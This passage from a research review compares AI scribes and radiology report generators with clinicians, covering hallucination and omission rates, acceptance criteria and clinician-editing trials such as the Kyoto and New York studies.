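The raters used a ten-item version of the PDQI-9, scored out of 50. For a visit about managing heart failure, the clinicians' notes averaged 38.4 and the scribes' 32.8, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The scribes' notes scored lower on all ten items across the five cases, especially on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

The gap was widest for a back pain visit with loud background noise. The clinicians averaged 43.8 and the scribes 20.3, according to a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The Hospitalist reported that the scribes also had particular trouble when people wore masks.

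In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician who was not involved in the study, suggested that AI scribes miss body language and hesitation. That may be a real problem in a clinic, but it doesn't explain this result, because the clinicians in the study worked from the same audio. Andrews also said that when one of her own patients mentioned she could try to eat more meat for protein, the scribe wrongly inferred that the patient was a vegetarian.

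Reddy's results are hard to reconcile with those of the earlier study of 18 pairs of notes. Raters in that study preferred the scribe mainly for its thoroughness and organisation, two of the qualities on which Reddy's scribes did worst. Some of the difference may come from the human notes, since clinicians may write more thoroughly for a study than between appointments. Reddy also had only about three human notes per case, so a few careful writers could have raised the human average considerably. The noisy recording clearly hurt the scribes, but they also scored lower in the heart failure case.

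### Error rates without a clinician's note for comparison

The pilot at the University of California, Davis, measured errors in drafts from real visits but had no physician-written notes for comparison. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with a commercial ambient scribe. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to check 20 drafts, but the median number checked was 11. The physicians relied on memory rather than a transcript, so they could overlook an omission if they had forgotten the fact themselves.

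They found nothing wrong with 68% of the 356 drafts they checked. Besides the omissions and unsupported statements, 9.3% of drafts misstated or misattributed something mentioned during the visit. One draft listed the spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's.

Omissions were more common than unsupported statements but less often serious. Physicians saw a risk of serious harm in 9 of the 41 drafts with an unsupported statement and 7 of the 64 with an omission. In one serious case, the draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. These numbers are small, though, and the danger of a false instruction is easier to recognize than the danger of an omission.

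Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted errors by the sentence. They generated 450 notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups for each transcript. They recruited 50 doctors and had two check each note against its transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The transcripts did not support 191 (1.47%) of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, and the notes left out something relevant from 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The doctors classed 84 of the unsupported sentences and 286 of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

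These rates look less reassuring when counted per note. An average note had about 29 sentences, so 1.47% means roughly two unsupported sentences in every five notes. There were also 3.8 omissions per note on average, of which 0.6 were major. The omission percentage is low partly because transcripts contain a lot of greetings and small talk that don't need to be in a note.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches Asgari's per-sentence rate, so it probably isn't comparable with per-document rates.

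The 18 set-ups also differed greatly from one another. Three of them produced these totals, each across 25 notes:

| Set-up | Major unsupported sentences | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with a simple outline | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Instruction with a detailed template and style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Model lists the facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

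The first instruction told the model that every decision was "life or death". The second dropped that warning and told the model exactly what to record, such as drug allergies and symptoms the patient did not have. It also told the model to write "unknown" if nobody had mentioned the status of a medical problem. The second instruction produced fewer errors, although the fall from four unsupported sentences to one could be chance. Having the model list the facts first made the notes so much worse that the researchers abandoned the idea. The error rate depends on the instructions as well as the model, so a hospital that rewrites the instructions needs to measure it again.

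Asgari and colleagues say that their best set-ups made fewer major errors than people do, but clinicians wrote no notes in the study. The human figure they cite, at least one error and four omissions per note, comes from other research that did not assess how serious the errors were. Asgari and colleagues also refined the instructions repeatedly on the same 25 consultations, so the best results may not carry over to new ones. The researchers also had a commercial interest. When they first posted the work in September 2024, all six authors listed an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company with its own ambient scribe.

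The Canadian province of Ontario also had evaluators try out scribes before it approved 20 suppliers that clinicians could buy from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed that process without running new tests. It reported that the evaluators had recorded errors in the notes from most of the approved products, including wrong, invented and incomplete information.

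Press accounts give more detail and report slightly worse results. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the tests used two simulated consultations, and all 20 products had some problem with accuracy. *The AI Scribe Illusion*, a Trust the Evidence newsletter article critical of scribes, reports that nine products invented content, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed important mental health details in at least one consultation. It also reports that six produced incomplete notes in both consultations.

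These counts show that approved scribes can fail in these ways, but with only two consultations per product, they give little indication of how often. The tests also had no clinicians' notes for comparison. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the errors had occurred in testing and not in use with patients. His description of the tests is fair, but the province went on to approve the products.

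The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk, provided that buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. Unreviewed notes would not meet the second condition.

### Gaps that recur and gaps that depend on conditions

Omissions are the most consistent weakness of unreviewed reports. GPT-4 Turbo left out twice as many relevant facts as the San Francisco physicians, and GPT-4o scored lower than the Groningen physicians on completeness. Omissions were the most common error in Davis, and Reddy's scribes were less thorough than the clinicians. The 18 pairs of visit notes are the main exception.

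Unsupported statements follow no such pattern. In San Francisco the model made about as many as the physicians did, but in the Palm study the scribe's notes contained more of them than the specialists' notes did.

Poor audio makes a large difference, but clean audio would not remove the other errors. Asgari and colleagues supplied written transcripts, so mishearing by a scribe could not have caused the errors in their notes. They still classed 56 of the 191 unsupported sentences as errors of negation, which can record a symptom the patient has as absent.

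Missing context causes a different kind of error. The Groningen tool, for example, had no direct access to laboratory results. In the emergency department study, many of the invented details involved information the hospital had deleted. The scribes in the Fox audit had no patient record to draw on, and they made up names and dates. A better model might leave a blank instead of inventing a detail, but it could not supply a result it never received.

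The effect of a long record is harder to judge because the San Francisco study excluded the longest records and the emergency notes were short. Models that accept more text remove the need to exclude long admissions, but they still have to select which facts to keep.

### Tests with newer models

According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objected that the Ontario tests were several years old and that later scribes are better. Newer models have improved on older ones before. In the emergency department study, GPT-4 made fewer errors of every kind than GPT-3.5-turbo on the same 100 visits, and it left out less even though its summaries were shorter.

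It is unclear whether the gap between models and clinicians has narrowed since then. The comparisons in San Francisco, Groningen and Kyoto (which included unedited drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) took place between July 2024 and April 2025, and newer models have since superseded the three tested. In both San Francisco and Groningen, the models' summaries were shorter and less complete than the physicians' but received similar overall ratings. Because the two studies used different patients, scales and raters, they can't show whether GPT-4o was closer to physicians than GPT-4 Turbo had been.

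Recently published studies may have tested older models. Carenzo and colleagues published their Imperial College evaluation in July 2026, but it used GPT-4. Reddy's study, published in April 2026, does not name the products it tested, so its low scores may come from older software.

The most recent results, from the Fox audit of notes written between June and August 2026, show that current scribes still make errors that are hard to dispute. The audit had no clinicians' notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether a clinician would have made fewer. The most direct test would be to give a current model the same 100 San Francisco admissions and have blinded reviewers compare its summaries with the physicians' originals.

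## How good are unreviewed reports written from medical images?

Radiologists accept chest X-ray reports written by the best specialised models about as often as those written by other radiologists, at least when the test allows minor corrections. Other models do much worse on the same images, and there is little comparable evidence on other kinds of scan.

### Finding an abnormality and describing it

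A model that writes a radiology report from an image has to find any abnormality itself, whereas a model that writes a discharge summary works from notes in which clinicians have already recorded what is wrong with the patient. If the radiology model misses a tumour, it can still write a fluent report of clear lungs, and nobody could detect the mistake without looking at the image.

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 26-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His X-ray showed a large pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Lingshu, a model from Alibaba, left it out of its report. In a case described in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study*, a model correctly reported a broken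 collarbone that the radiologist's report had missed, but also reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there and mentioned a CT scan it had never received.

When the source is an image, an omission is a visible abnormality that the report leaves out, which studies call a false negative. An unsupported statement can be a false positive, such as the invented pneumothorax, or information that the image could not have supplied, such as the CT scan. Lim and colleagues count only the second kind as a hallucination, so a report with an invented pneumothorax could still count as free of hallucinations.

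Models often have less information than radiologists, who can compare an X-ray with last year's to tell a new nodule from an old scar. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, Paul Babyn and Scott Adams of the University of Saskatchewan point out that the tool under study considered a single X-ray, without earlier images or relevant clinical context.

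Writing an impression from a radiologist's findings is closer to summarising notes than to interpreting images. The radiologist has already examined the images, so the model doesn't have to find anything in them, but it cannot add a lesion the radiologist overlooked. A good result on this task is therefore not evidence that a model can read a scan.

### A review of 101 studies

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2026. Of these, 66 tested autonomous generation, 15 tested drafting under human supervision and 20 tested tools that edit or structure existing text. "Autonomous" again means that researchers graded the reports unedited, not that a hospital released them unread. The largest group, 36 studies, covered chest X-rays. Only five of the 101 were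 prospective or took place in routine work.

Huang and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in 15 studies, high in 72, serious in 14 and low in none. These ratings are rough because the reviewers assessed most studies with their own checklist, which nobody has formally validated, and did not calculate how well they agreed with each other.

However, nearly all of the 68 studies assessed with that checklist shared two of the weaknesses. Sixty-one had a high risk of bias from missing or unclear blinding, and all 68 had a high or serious risk of bias from the way they handled failed reports. Suppose a model produces nothing usable for 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and radiologists accept its reports on 720 of the other 900. The acceptance rate is 80% if the researchers exclude the failures and 72% if they count them.

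The reviewers had planned a meta-analysis, which combines several studies into one estimate, but no outcome had the required two or more studies with compatible tasks, comparisons, definitions and data. An average of the studies' percentages would have no clear meaning because each study counted something different. One counted reports that a radiologist would accept, and another counted reports that were indistinguishable from human ones. Tanno and colleagues counted reports that raters considered at least as good as a clinician's (77.7% in one dataset and 56.1% in another), although both the model and the clinicians made clinically significant errors.

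Many studies also counted ratings instead of patients. If four radiologists rate each of 1,000 X-rays, the study has 4,000 ratings but only 1,000 cases. Treating the ratings as independent overstates the precision of the results, and correcting for this requires data that the studies often didn't publish.

Only 36 of the 101 studies reviewed by Huang and colleagues reported any human evaluation of clinically relevant outcomes, such as acceptability, errors or reporting time. Text overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE were common. Huang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for acceptance, preference, safety and workload. They excluded preprints, so the review may underrepresent the newest models.

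### Chest X-ray reports accepted without changes

Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, trained a model on 8.8 million pairs of chest X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals and tested it on 2,145 other X-rays. Four radiologists rated three reports on each image: one from the specialised model, one from a radiologist and one from GPT-4Vision, an early general-purpose OpenAI model that could process images. Raters counted a report as acceptable only if they would endorse it as their own without changes.

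| Four raters, 8,580 ratings per source | Specialised model | Radiologists | GPT-4Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without changes | 70.5% (6,047) | 73.3% (6,288) | 29.6% (2,536) |
| False-negative finding | 18.5% (1,584) | 17.8% (1,527) | |
| False-positive finding | 11.3% (971) | 9.7% (831) | |
| Median agreement with the report (1 to 5) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Median quality (1 to 5) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

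The error counts come from Huang and colleagues, and the radiologists' medians come from EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*. The review's text gives the model's false positives as 1,527, which is the radiologists' count of false negatives. The review's summary table gives 971, and only that number matches 11.3%.

The specialised model did almost as well as the radiologists, but their reports were a low standard to match. Raters would have changed more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports, and they recorded a missed finding in nearly one in five ratings. The radiologists wrote those reports in ordinary practice, whereas the raters knew they were in a study and may have looked harder.

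Raters ranked the model's report first of the three in 60.0% of cases, even though they accepted it slightly less often than the radiologist's. Both results can be true because a ranking, like a preference vote, shows only how the reports compare with each other.

Hong and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities that the model reported. It was 95.3% for pneumothorax and 92.6% for air under the skin, both of which the researchers considered critical. According to EMJ, sensitivity across all 13 findings tested was 83.2% (1,821 of 2,190), so the model missed about one in six.

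Acceptance also depends on the radiologist. In a later study by Hong and co-authors, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from a model. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* reports that the share of drafts they approved without revision increased considerably over time. The researchers thought this suggested growing confidence in the drafts, which could mean that the radiologists had learned what the model does well or that they had become less critical.

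### How the threshold changes the conclusion

In September 2025, Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues published a test of KARA-CXR, version 1.0.0.3, a model from the South Korean company Soombit.ai. The test used X-rays taken from 1,539 people between 2020 and 2022, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). The X-rays came from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public collection of outpatient images. The comparison with radiologists' reports excluded the intensive care X-rays.

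Seven thoracic radiologists judged whether each report was acceptable. Under the standard criterion, a report passed if it needed no revision or only a minor one. Under the stringent criterion, it had to need no revision at all. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* gives the results for both, and subtraction gives the last two rows of this table:

| | KARA-CXR | Radiologists |
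|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, standard criterion | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable, stringent criterion | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Acceptable only after minor revision | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| Not acceptable under either criterion | 11.6% | 10.8% |

The gap in acceptability is 0.8 percentage points under the standard criterion, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36), and 8.9 points under the stringent criterion, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Whether the study's reports appear as acceptable as a radiologist's or clearly less acceptable therefore depends on the criterion.

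The standard criterion is reasonable for a hospital that plans to have every draft reviewed, because a radiologist will make the minor revisions. If the model works alone, nobody makes them, so the stringent criterion applies. A third of the model's reports would then go out with something a thoracic radiologist would have changed, compared with a quarter of the radiologists' reports. Some of those changes would only concern wording, so these figures are not rates of dangerous errors.

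Reports with similar acceptance rates can also contain different kinds of mistakes. Hwang and colleagues compared how well the reports identified X-rays with referable abnormalities, meaning ones that call for further attention. The model's reports flagged 81.2% of these X-rays (sensitivity), while the radiologists' reports flagged 59.4%. The model's reports correctly left unflagged 81.0% of the X-rays without such an abnormality (specificity), compared with 93.6% for the radiologists' reports.

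Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays have a referable abnormality. At these rates, the model would catch 162 of them and raise 152 false alarms, while the radiologists would catch 119 and raise 51. The model would miss 38 patients, compared with 81 for the radiologists, but about a hundred more people would face unnecessary follow-up. That may be worthwhile in an emergency department but not at a health check-up, where most people are well.

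Most of the radiologists surveyed in the study did not consider the model's reports reliable enough to replace those written by radiologists.

### Five models on the same X-rays

Lim and colleagues applied the same two criteria to five models. The X-rays came from 478 patients who went to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital between January 2022 and April 2025. All had a fever or respiratory symptoms and had a CT scan on the same day. The models received only the X-ray. Three thoracic radiologists rated the models' reports and the original radiologist's report without knowing the source of each.

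The raters used RADPEER, a system that the American College of Radiology developed for checking radiologists' work, to score disagreement. Its worst score, 3b, means an unacceptable, clinically significant miss.

| Source of report | Worst RADPEER score (3b) | Acceptable, standard | Acceptable, stringent | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
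| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 5.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma (Google DeepMind) | 16.8% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 24.5% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | 25.9% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 43.0% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

Clear language was a poor guide to accuracy. Lingshu wrote some of the clearest reports but made serious misses most often, and it mentioned none of the nine pneumothoraces. MedGemma's reports were the hardest to read but had fewer serious misses than any other model's except AIRead's. Their median length was 275 words, compared with five for the radiologists' reports, and they tended to list possibilities. One described a lung squashed by a pneumothorax as a possible tumour, infection or fluid. According to the supplement by Lim and colleagues, MedGemma's only instruction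 was "Describe this X-ray", so a more specific one might have produced better reports.

AIRead beat the radiologists under both criteria, whereas KARA-CXR had only matched them under the standard one. Much of the difference is probably due to the radiologists' reports scoring lower in the AIRead study, where 43.5% passed the stringent criterion, compared with 75.7% in Hwang's study. The patients in the AIRead study were ill enough to need a CT scan, and the human reports were very short. A national strike by trainee doctors had also increased the workload of the senior radiologists who wrote about a quarter of the reports. Inexperience doesn't explain the low scores, since board-certified radiologists' reports got the worst RADPEER score slightly more often than residents' reports (15.8% against 13.3%).

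The CT scans allowed an independent check of what each report had missed. AIRead mentioned 41 of 112 nodules or masses, and the radiologists mentioned 23. Of the 366 patients who had no nodule or mass, AIRead reported one in 46 and the radiologists in 11. Neither the radiologists nor any of the models identified the ten cases of miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through the lungs. CT shows many things that are faint or invisible on an X-ray, so nobody could have found every nodule. Even so, a report from any of these sources that mentions no nodule is weak evidence that the patient has none.

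The favourable results on chest X-rays are less independent than they look. Lim and colleagues cite Hong's study as their source for AIRead, and the training data reported for KARA-CXR match Hong's in size and number of hospitals, so all three studies probably tested versions of the same model. The Lim study also lists Soombit.ai among its author affiliations.

Hong has since compared another set of four generative models. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, she reports that acceptability rates ranged from 28% to 67% and hallucination rates from 5% to 55%. She expects researchers to solve hallucinations soon, but does not think current models are ready to sign reports.

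Specialists who have tried the better products are cautious too. The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology surveyed experts for a 2025 position statement, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*. According to jryoungw's blog post *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, 20 thoracic radiologists tried KARA-CXR and AIRead on 60 X-rays from their own hospitals, covering six clinical settings. Health screening was the only setting where they reached a consensus that the drafts were reliable and appropriate to use if a radiologist validates each one.

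### Impressions written from a radiologist's findings

General-purpose models do better when a radiologist has already described the images. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used 200 CT reports on cancer patients at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, from scans made between February 2023 and August 2024. Four radiologists had each written 50 of them. Two models then wrote new impressions from the findings, the reason for the scan and the imaging protocol.

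One was a specialised model that the company Rad AI had fine-tuned (trained further) on two to five years of past reports by each of the four radiologists. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. It received detailed instructions but no example reports.

The raters did not know who or what had written each impression. They were the four original radiologists, who judged their own cases at least six months after the last scans, three other radiologists and three oncologists. Each quality has a score from 1 to 3:

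| Reader | Quality | Original impression | Rad AI model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | Completeness | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.95 |
| | Correctness | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| | Conciseness | 2.75 | 2.84 | 1.30 |
| Other radiologists | Completeness | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
| | Correctness | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| | Conciseness | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| Oncologists | Clarity | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.92 |
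| | Clinical utility | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.69 |

Both groups of radiologists strongly preferred the original impressions, written by radiologists, and those from the Rad AI model over those from GPT-4.1. They didn't consider GPT-4.1's impressions less correct, but these averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the originals and 34 for the Rad AI model. The oncologists, who use these reports to treat patients, had no significant preference and found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer. If only radiologists had rated the impressions, GPT-4.1 would have looked much worse than it did to the oncologists.

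All three sources received low ratings for potential harm. But the raters agreed poorly. Among the other radiologists, Krippendorff's alpha for correctness was 0.03, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most scores were also close to the maximum, as with the Arabic-English scribe's notes. The similar correctness scores are therefore weak evidence that the three sources are equally accurate, and 200 cases are too few to rule out rare but serious errors.

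Rad AI funded the study and helped pay for its publication. The paper states that the funder had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript, but it also states that Phadke, a current or former Rad AI employee, wrote the first draft and took part in the statistical analysis. The comparison also favoured the company's model, which had learned each radiologist's style from thousands of earlier decisions about what to include, while GPT-4.1 had not.

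The contrast with GPT-4Vision's 29.6% acceptance rate on chest X-rays fits the idea that finding an abnormality is harder than summarizing findings, although the models, scans and rating scales differ too much for a direct comparison. The Moffitt study didn't test whether the models could find abnormalities, because they worked from findings a radiologist had dictated. If the radiologist had overlooked a metastasis, both models could have written an impression that summarized the findings correctly but was wrong about the patient.

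## Does clinician review improve a draft, and how long does it take?

Clinicians who edit a model's draft generally make it better, and in one small randomised trial the edited reports scored higher than reports that clinicians wrote on their own. It is less certain that editing a draft saves time. Most measured savings are small, and in some studies editing took about as long as writing the report.

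### Quality in the Kyoto trial

Few studies have measured both the quality of edited reports and the time clinicians spend editing them. Takayama and colleagues found two earlier studies that timed clinicians editing drafts, one on discharge summaries and one on supervisory notes. Editing was quicker than writing in both, but neither assessed the quality of the edited documents.

The Kyoto trial, run in the hospital's ophthalmology department in early 2025, measured both whether clinician review improved drafts and how long it took. Eight physicians edited drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and nine filled in the same templates unaided. Everyone worked through the six fictional eye patients in the same order and wrote each discharge summary before the referral letter. Both groups could copy and paste from the record, but the editing group could not ask the model for a second draft.

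Ophthalmologists who did not know which group a document came from gave each one an overall score out of 10. The averages, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| | Clinician review | Clinician alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 (7.4 to 8.2) | 6.9 (6.3 to 7.6) | 6.0 (5.5 to 6.5) |
| Referral letter | 8.0 (7.6 to 8.4) | 6.8 (6.2 to 7.4) | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.8) |

Clinician review raised the average score by 1.8 points for summaries and 2.7 for referral letters, compared with the model-alone documents, which are the same drafts before editing. The published tables include no significance test for this comparison, but the confidence intervals are far apart.

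To compare each arrangement with clinicians writing alone, the researchers used linear mixed models. These allow for the fact that one physician's six summaries tend to resemble each other, so 54 summaries by nine people carry less information than 54 summaries by 54 people. The estimated differences from clinicians alone were:

| Outcome | Arrangement | Difference | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
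| Summary, quality | Clinician review | +0.84 points | −0.24 to 1.91 | .12 |
| Summary, quality | Model alone | −0.96 points | −2.03 to 0.12 | .078 |
| Referral, quality | Clinician review | +1.17 points | 0.41 to 1.93 | .004 |
| Referral, quality | Model alone | −1.48 points | −2.24 to −0.72 | <.001 |
| Summary, time | Clinician review | −59.4 seconds | −150.6 to 31.7 | .18 |
| Referral, time | Clinician review | +52.9 seconds | −7.0 to 112.9 | .08 |

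Only the two differences in the quality of referral letters are statistically significant. The researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons, but both differences would remain significant under a strict correction for the four quality comparisons, which requires P < .0125. The trial's results for discharge summaries are consistent with edited drafts being no better than what physicians write unaided.

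Takayama and colleagues also ran ordinary regressions that treat every document as independent. In these, all six differences are significant, including both differences in time. The estimates barely change, but the intervals are narrower because the regressions don't account for each physician having produced several documents. The mixed models are therefore more trustworthy here.

The raters also scored six qualities, including completeness (which the trial calls medical accuracy), language, conciseness and possible harm. Edited drafts scored better than physicians' own documents on nearly all of them, and unedited drafts scored worst on most. On possible harm, however, unedited drafts scored about as well as the physicians' documents. Much of the improvement over physicians' own documents may therefore be in completeness and wording rather than safety, although six cases are too few to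 learn much about rare, dangerous errors.

The researchers suggest that the draft collects and organises the facts, so the physician can give more attention to judging them. Another possibility is that the software fills in every heading of the template, including those a hurried physician would cover only briefly.

### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial was a pilot, and the researchers say its results suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. They randomised 21 physicians, but four withdrew for lack of time, three of them from the editing group. None of the four had yet learned which group they were in, so dislike of the software cannot explain the withdrawals. The remaining groups of eight and nine were small enough that one or two unusually careful writers could shift an average.

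Only one rater scored each case, so we don't know how far another ophthalmologist would have agreed. All five raters co-authored the paper, and the two who wrote the invented cases scored three of the six. The blinding was also imperfect. When asked which of the three groups each summary came from, the raters were right for 60.4% of the edited drafts and 75.9% of the summaries that physicians wrote alone, compared with about a third expected by chance. A rater who recognised an edited draft and expected it to be good could have scored it generously without meaning to.

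The model's 48 drafts of each type provide less evidence about how it performs alone than 48 independent drafts would. The researchers set its temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to 0, so the eight drafts of each case should have been nearly identical. The scores effectively describe six summaries and six referral letters. If the referral letter template contained one clumsy instruction, it would have lowered the score of every letter.

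The trial also involved a commercial interest, because the hospital department that ran it had developed the software, CocktailAI, with a company called Fitting Cloud. The ethics board that ruled the study exempt from approval belonged to Fitting Cloud's parent company. The researchers registered the trial in September 2025, six months after it ended, although they say they had settled the protocol and analysis plan before enrolling anyone.

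It is plausible that review improved the drafts despite these weaknesses, because a physician who can change anything in a draft should usually be able to improve it. The size of the gain is much less certain, and it may not carry over to other settings, because the cases were tidy, in Japanese and from one specialty, and the model was small. A better model would leave less for the physician to correct, so review might add fewer points to its drafts.

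### Residents editing hospital courses in New York

Small and colleagues measured how much work a draft needs before it meets a hospital's standard. For each of 100 admissions from December 2023, all lasting four to eight days, they had the hospital course that physicians wrote at the time and another that Epic's tool generated using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Ten residents did the editing. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each version, without knowing who or what had written it. The limits were meant to imitate the pressure of a working day. The averages were:

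| | Model's version | Physicians' version |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters changed | 617 | 782 |
| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The share edited is the number of changed characters divided by the length of the text before or after editing, whichever is longer. This makes the longer drafts look less heavily edited. Changing 600 characters edits 30% of a 2,000-character text but 40% of a 1,500-character one. The difference in the number of characters changed was not statistically significant (P = .63), so the residents may have done about as much typing on the longer drafts as on the shorter ones.

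The smaller change in meaning is better evidence that the model's drafts needed less substantial correction. The researchers measured this change by using another language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. Like edit distance, the resulting score barely changes when a clinician corrects a single word, even if the correction matters greatly to the patient.

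Eight senior hospital physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing their origin. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons. They rated the model's versions clearly more complete, with an average of +3.00 on a scale from −10 (physicians' version much better) to +10 (model's version much better). The versions did not differ significantly in conciseness, cohesion or total score.

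The model's versions did worse on accuracy, with an average of −0.98. The reviewers saw no difference in 129 of the 200 comparisons. They found the physicians' version more accurate in 52, usually only slightly, and preferred the model's in 19. The model's errors included inaccuracies and unsupported statements, and the reviewers attributed many of them to awkward language and events in the wrong order.

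Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that a model's draft may lead time-pressed clinicians to let more errors into the record than they do now. It also makes it harder to interpret the finding that the model's drafts needed less editing. A resident might change little because the draft has few errors, or because three minutes is too short to find the errors. Automation bias could also reduce editing, but the residents did not know which drafts came from a model.

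The comparison was harder on the model in one way, because only one physician worked on each of its drafts, while two worked on each physician-written text. In practice, a second physician rarely edits what the first one wrote. Nobody rated the texts before editing, so the study can't show how much the residents improved either kind. The reviewers agreed exactly in only 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the quality they were judging. The study tested the model before adoption, and some of its authors work for Epic.

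In both the Kyoto and New York studies, physicians working from a draft produced good documents. Accuracy suffered slightly in New York but not in Kyoto. The New York residents had a strict time limit, while the Kyoto physicians could take as long as they liked. The time limit may explain the difference, but so may the models, the length of the records and the raters.

### Chest X-ray reports by a radiologist and a model together

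Tanno and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, tested a model called Flamingo-CXR that writes reports from chest X-rays. They first compared its unedited reports with radiologists' reports on the same patients. Among inpatients and outpatients, clinically significant errors occurred as follows:

| Reports with a clinically significant error | Share of cases |
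|---|---|
| Both the model's and the radiologist's | 24.8% |
| Only the model's | 22.8% |
| Only the radiologist's | 14.0% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 38.4% |

The model's reports had a significant error in 47.6% of cases and the radiologists' in 38.8%. The main argument for combining them is that in more than a third of cases, only one of the two reports had an error. If the radiologist caught every error that only the model made, and the draft prevented every error that only the radiologist made, significant errors would remain in about a quarter of cases or fewer. Real reviewers will do worse than this because they won't always recognise which version is right.

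The researchers then had radiologists revise the model's drafts, focusing on reports that contained errors. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation*, a review of such systems, reports that the radiologists replaced sentences or added content where they thought it necessary. In 80% of inpatient cases and 66% of intensive care cases, at least one radiologist on the rating panel judged the revised draft equal or preferable to a report written by an expert alone.

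These percentages are not comparable with the 77.7% and 56.1% for the model's unedited reports, which are only slightly lower. An unedited report counted as being as good as the clinician's if at least half of the raters thought so, whereas a joint report needed only one rater. The joint reports also began from drafts with errors, which makes them harder cases. The difference could therefore understate or overstate what editing added.

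Like any preference vote, this one does not show that the errors are gone. The share of joint reports with a clinically significant error would be more useful, since it could be compared with the 38.8% for radiologists alone. Huang and colleagues list acceptance and safety among the study's outcomes, but not efficiency, so the study adds no evidence on how long review takes.

### Time in Kyoto

The Kyoto physicians writing without a draft took about seven and a half minutes for a discharge summary and just under three for a referral letter. Having a draft cut the time for a summary by about 59 seconds and added about 53 seconds to the time for a letter. If both estimates were exactly right, a physician who wrote both documents for a patient would save about six seconds. But the intervals are wide, and the true effect on summaries could be anywhere from two and a half minutes saved to half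 a minute added.

Editing was quicker for the summaries of five of the six patients and slower for the letters of five. Takayama and colleagues think the type of document explains the difference. A summary has a standard structure, so facts copied into a fixed template are nearly ready to use. Physicians write referral letters in more individual ways, and the participants had to adapt text from a template one of the investigators wrote.

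The fixed order of tasks may also have contributed. The physicians who wrote alone had already composed a summary of the same case before they started the letter, so they could repeat its structure and wording from memory, while the editing group had to read a second unfamiliar text. The trial cannot separate these explanations because nobody wrote the letter first.

Unaided writing also took much less time here than the 15 to 30 minutes that April Liang estimated for a summary at Stanford, and a draft can save more time on a longer task.

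### Editing and reading times in radiology

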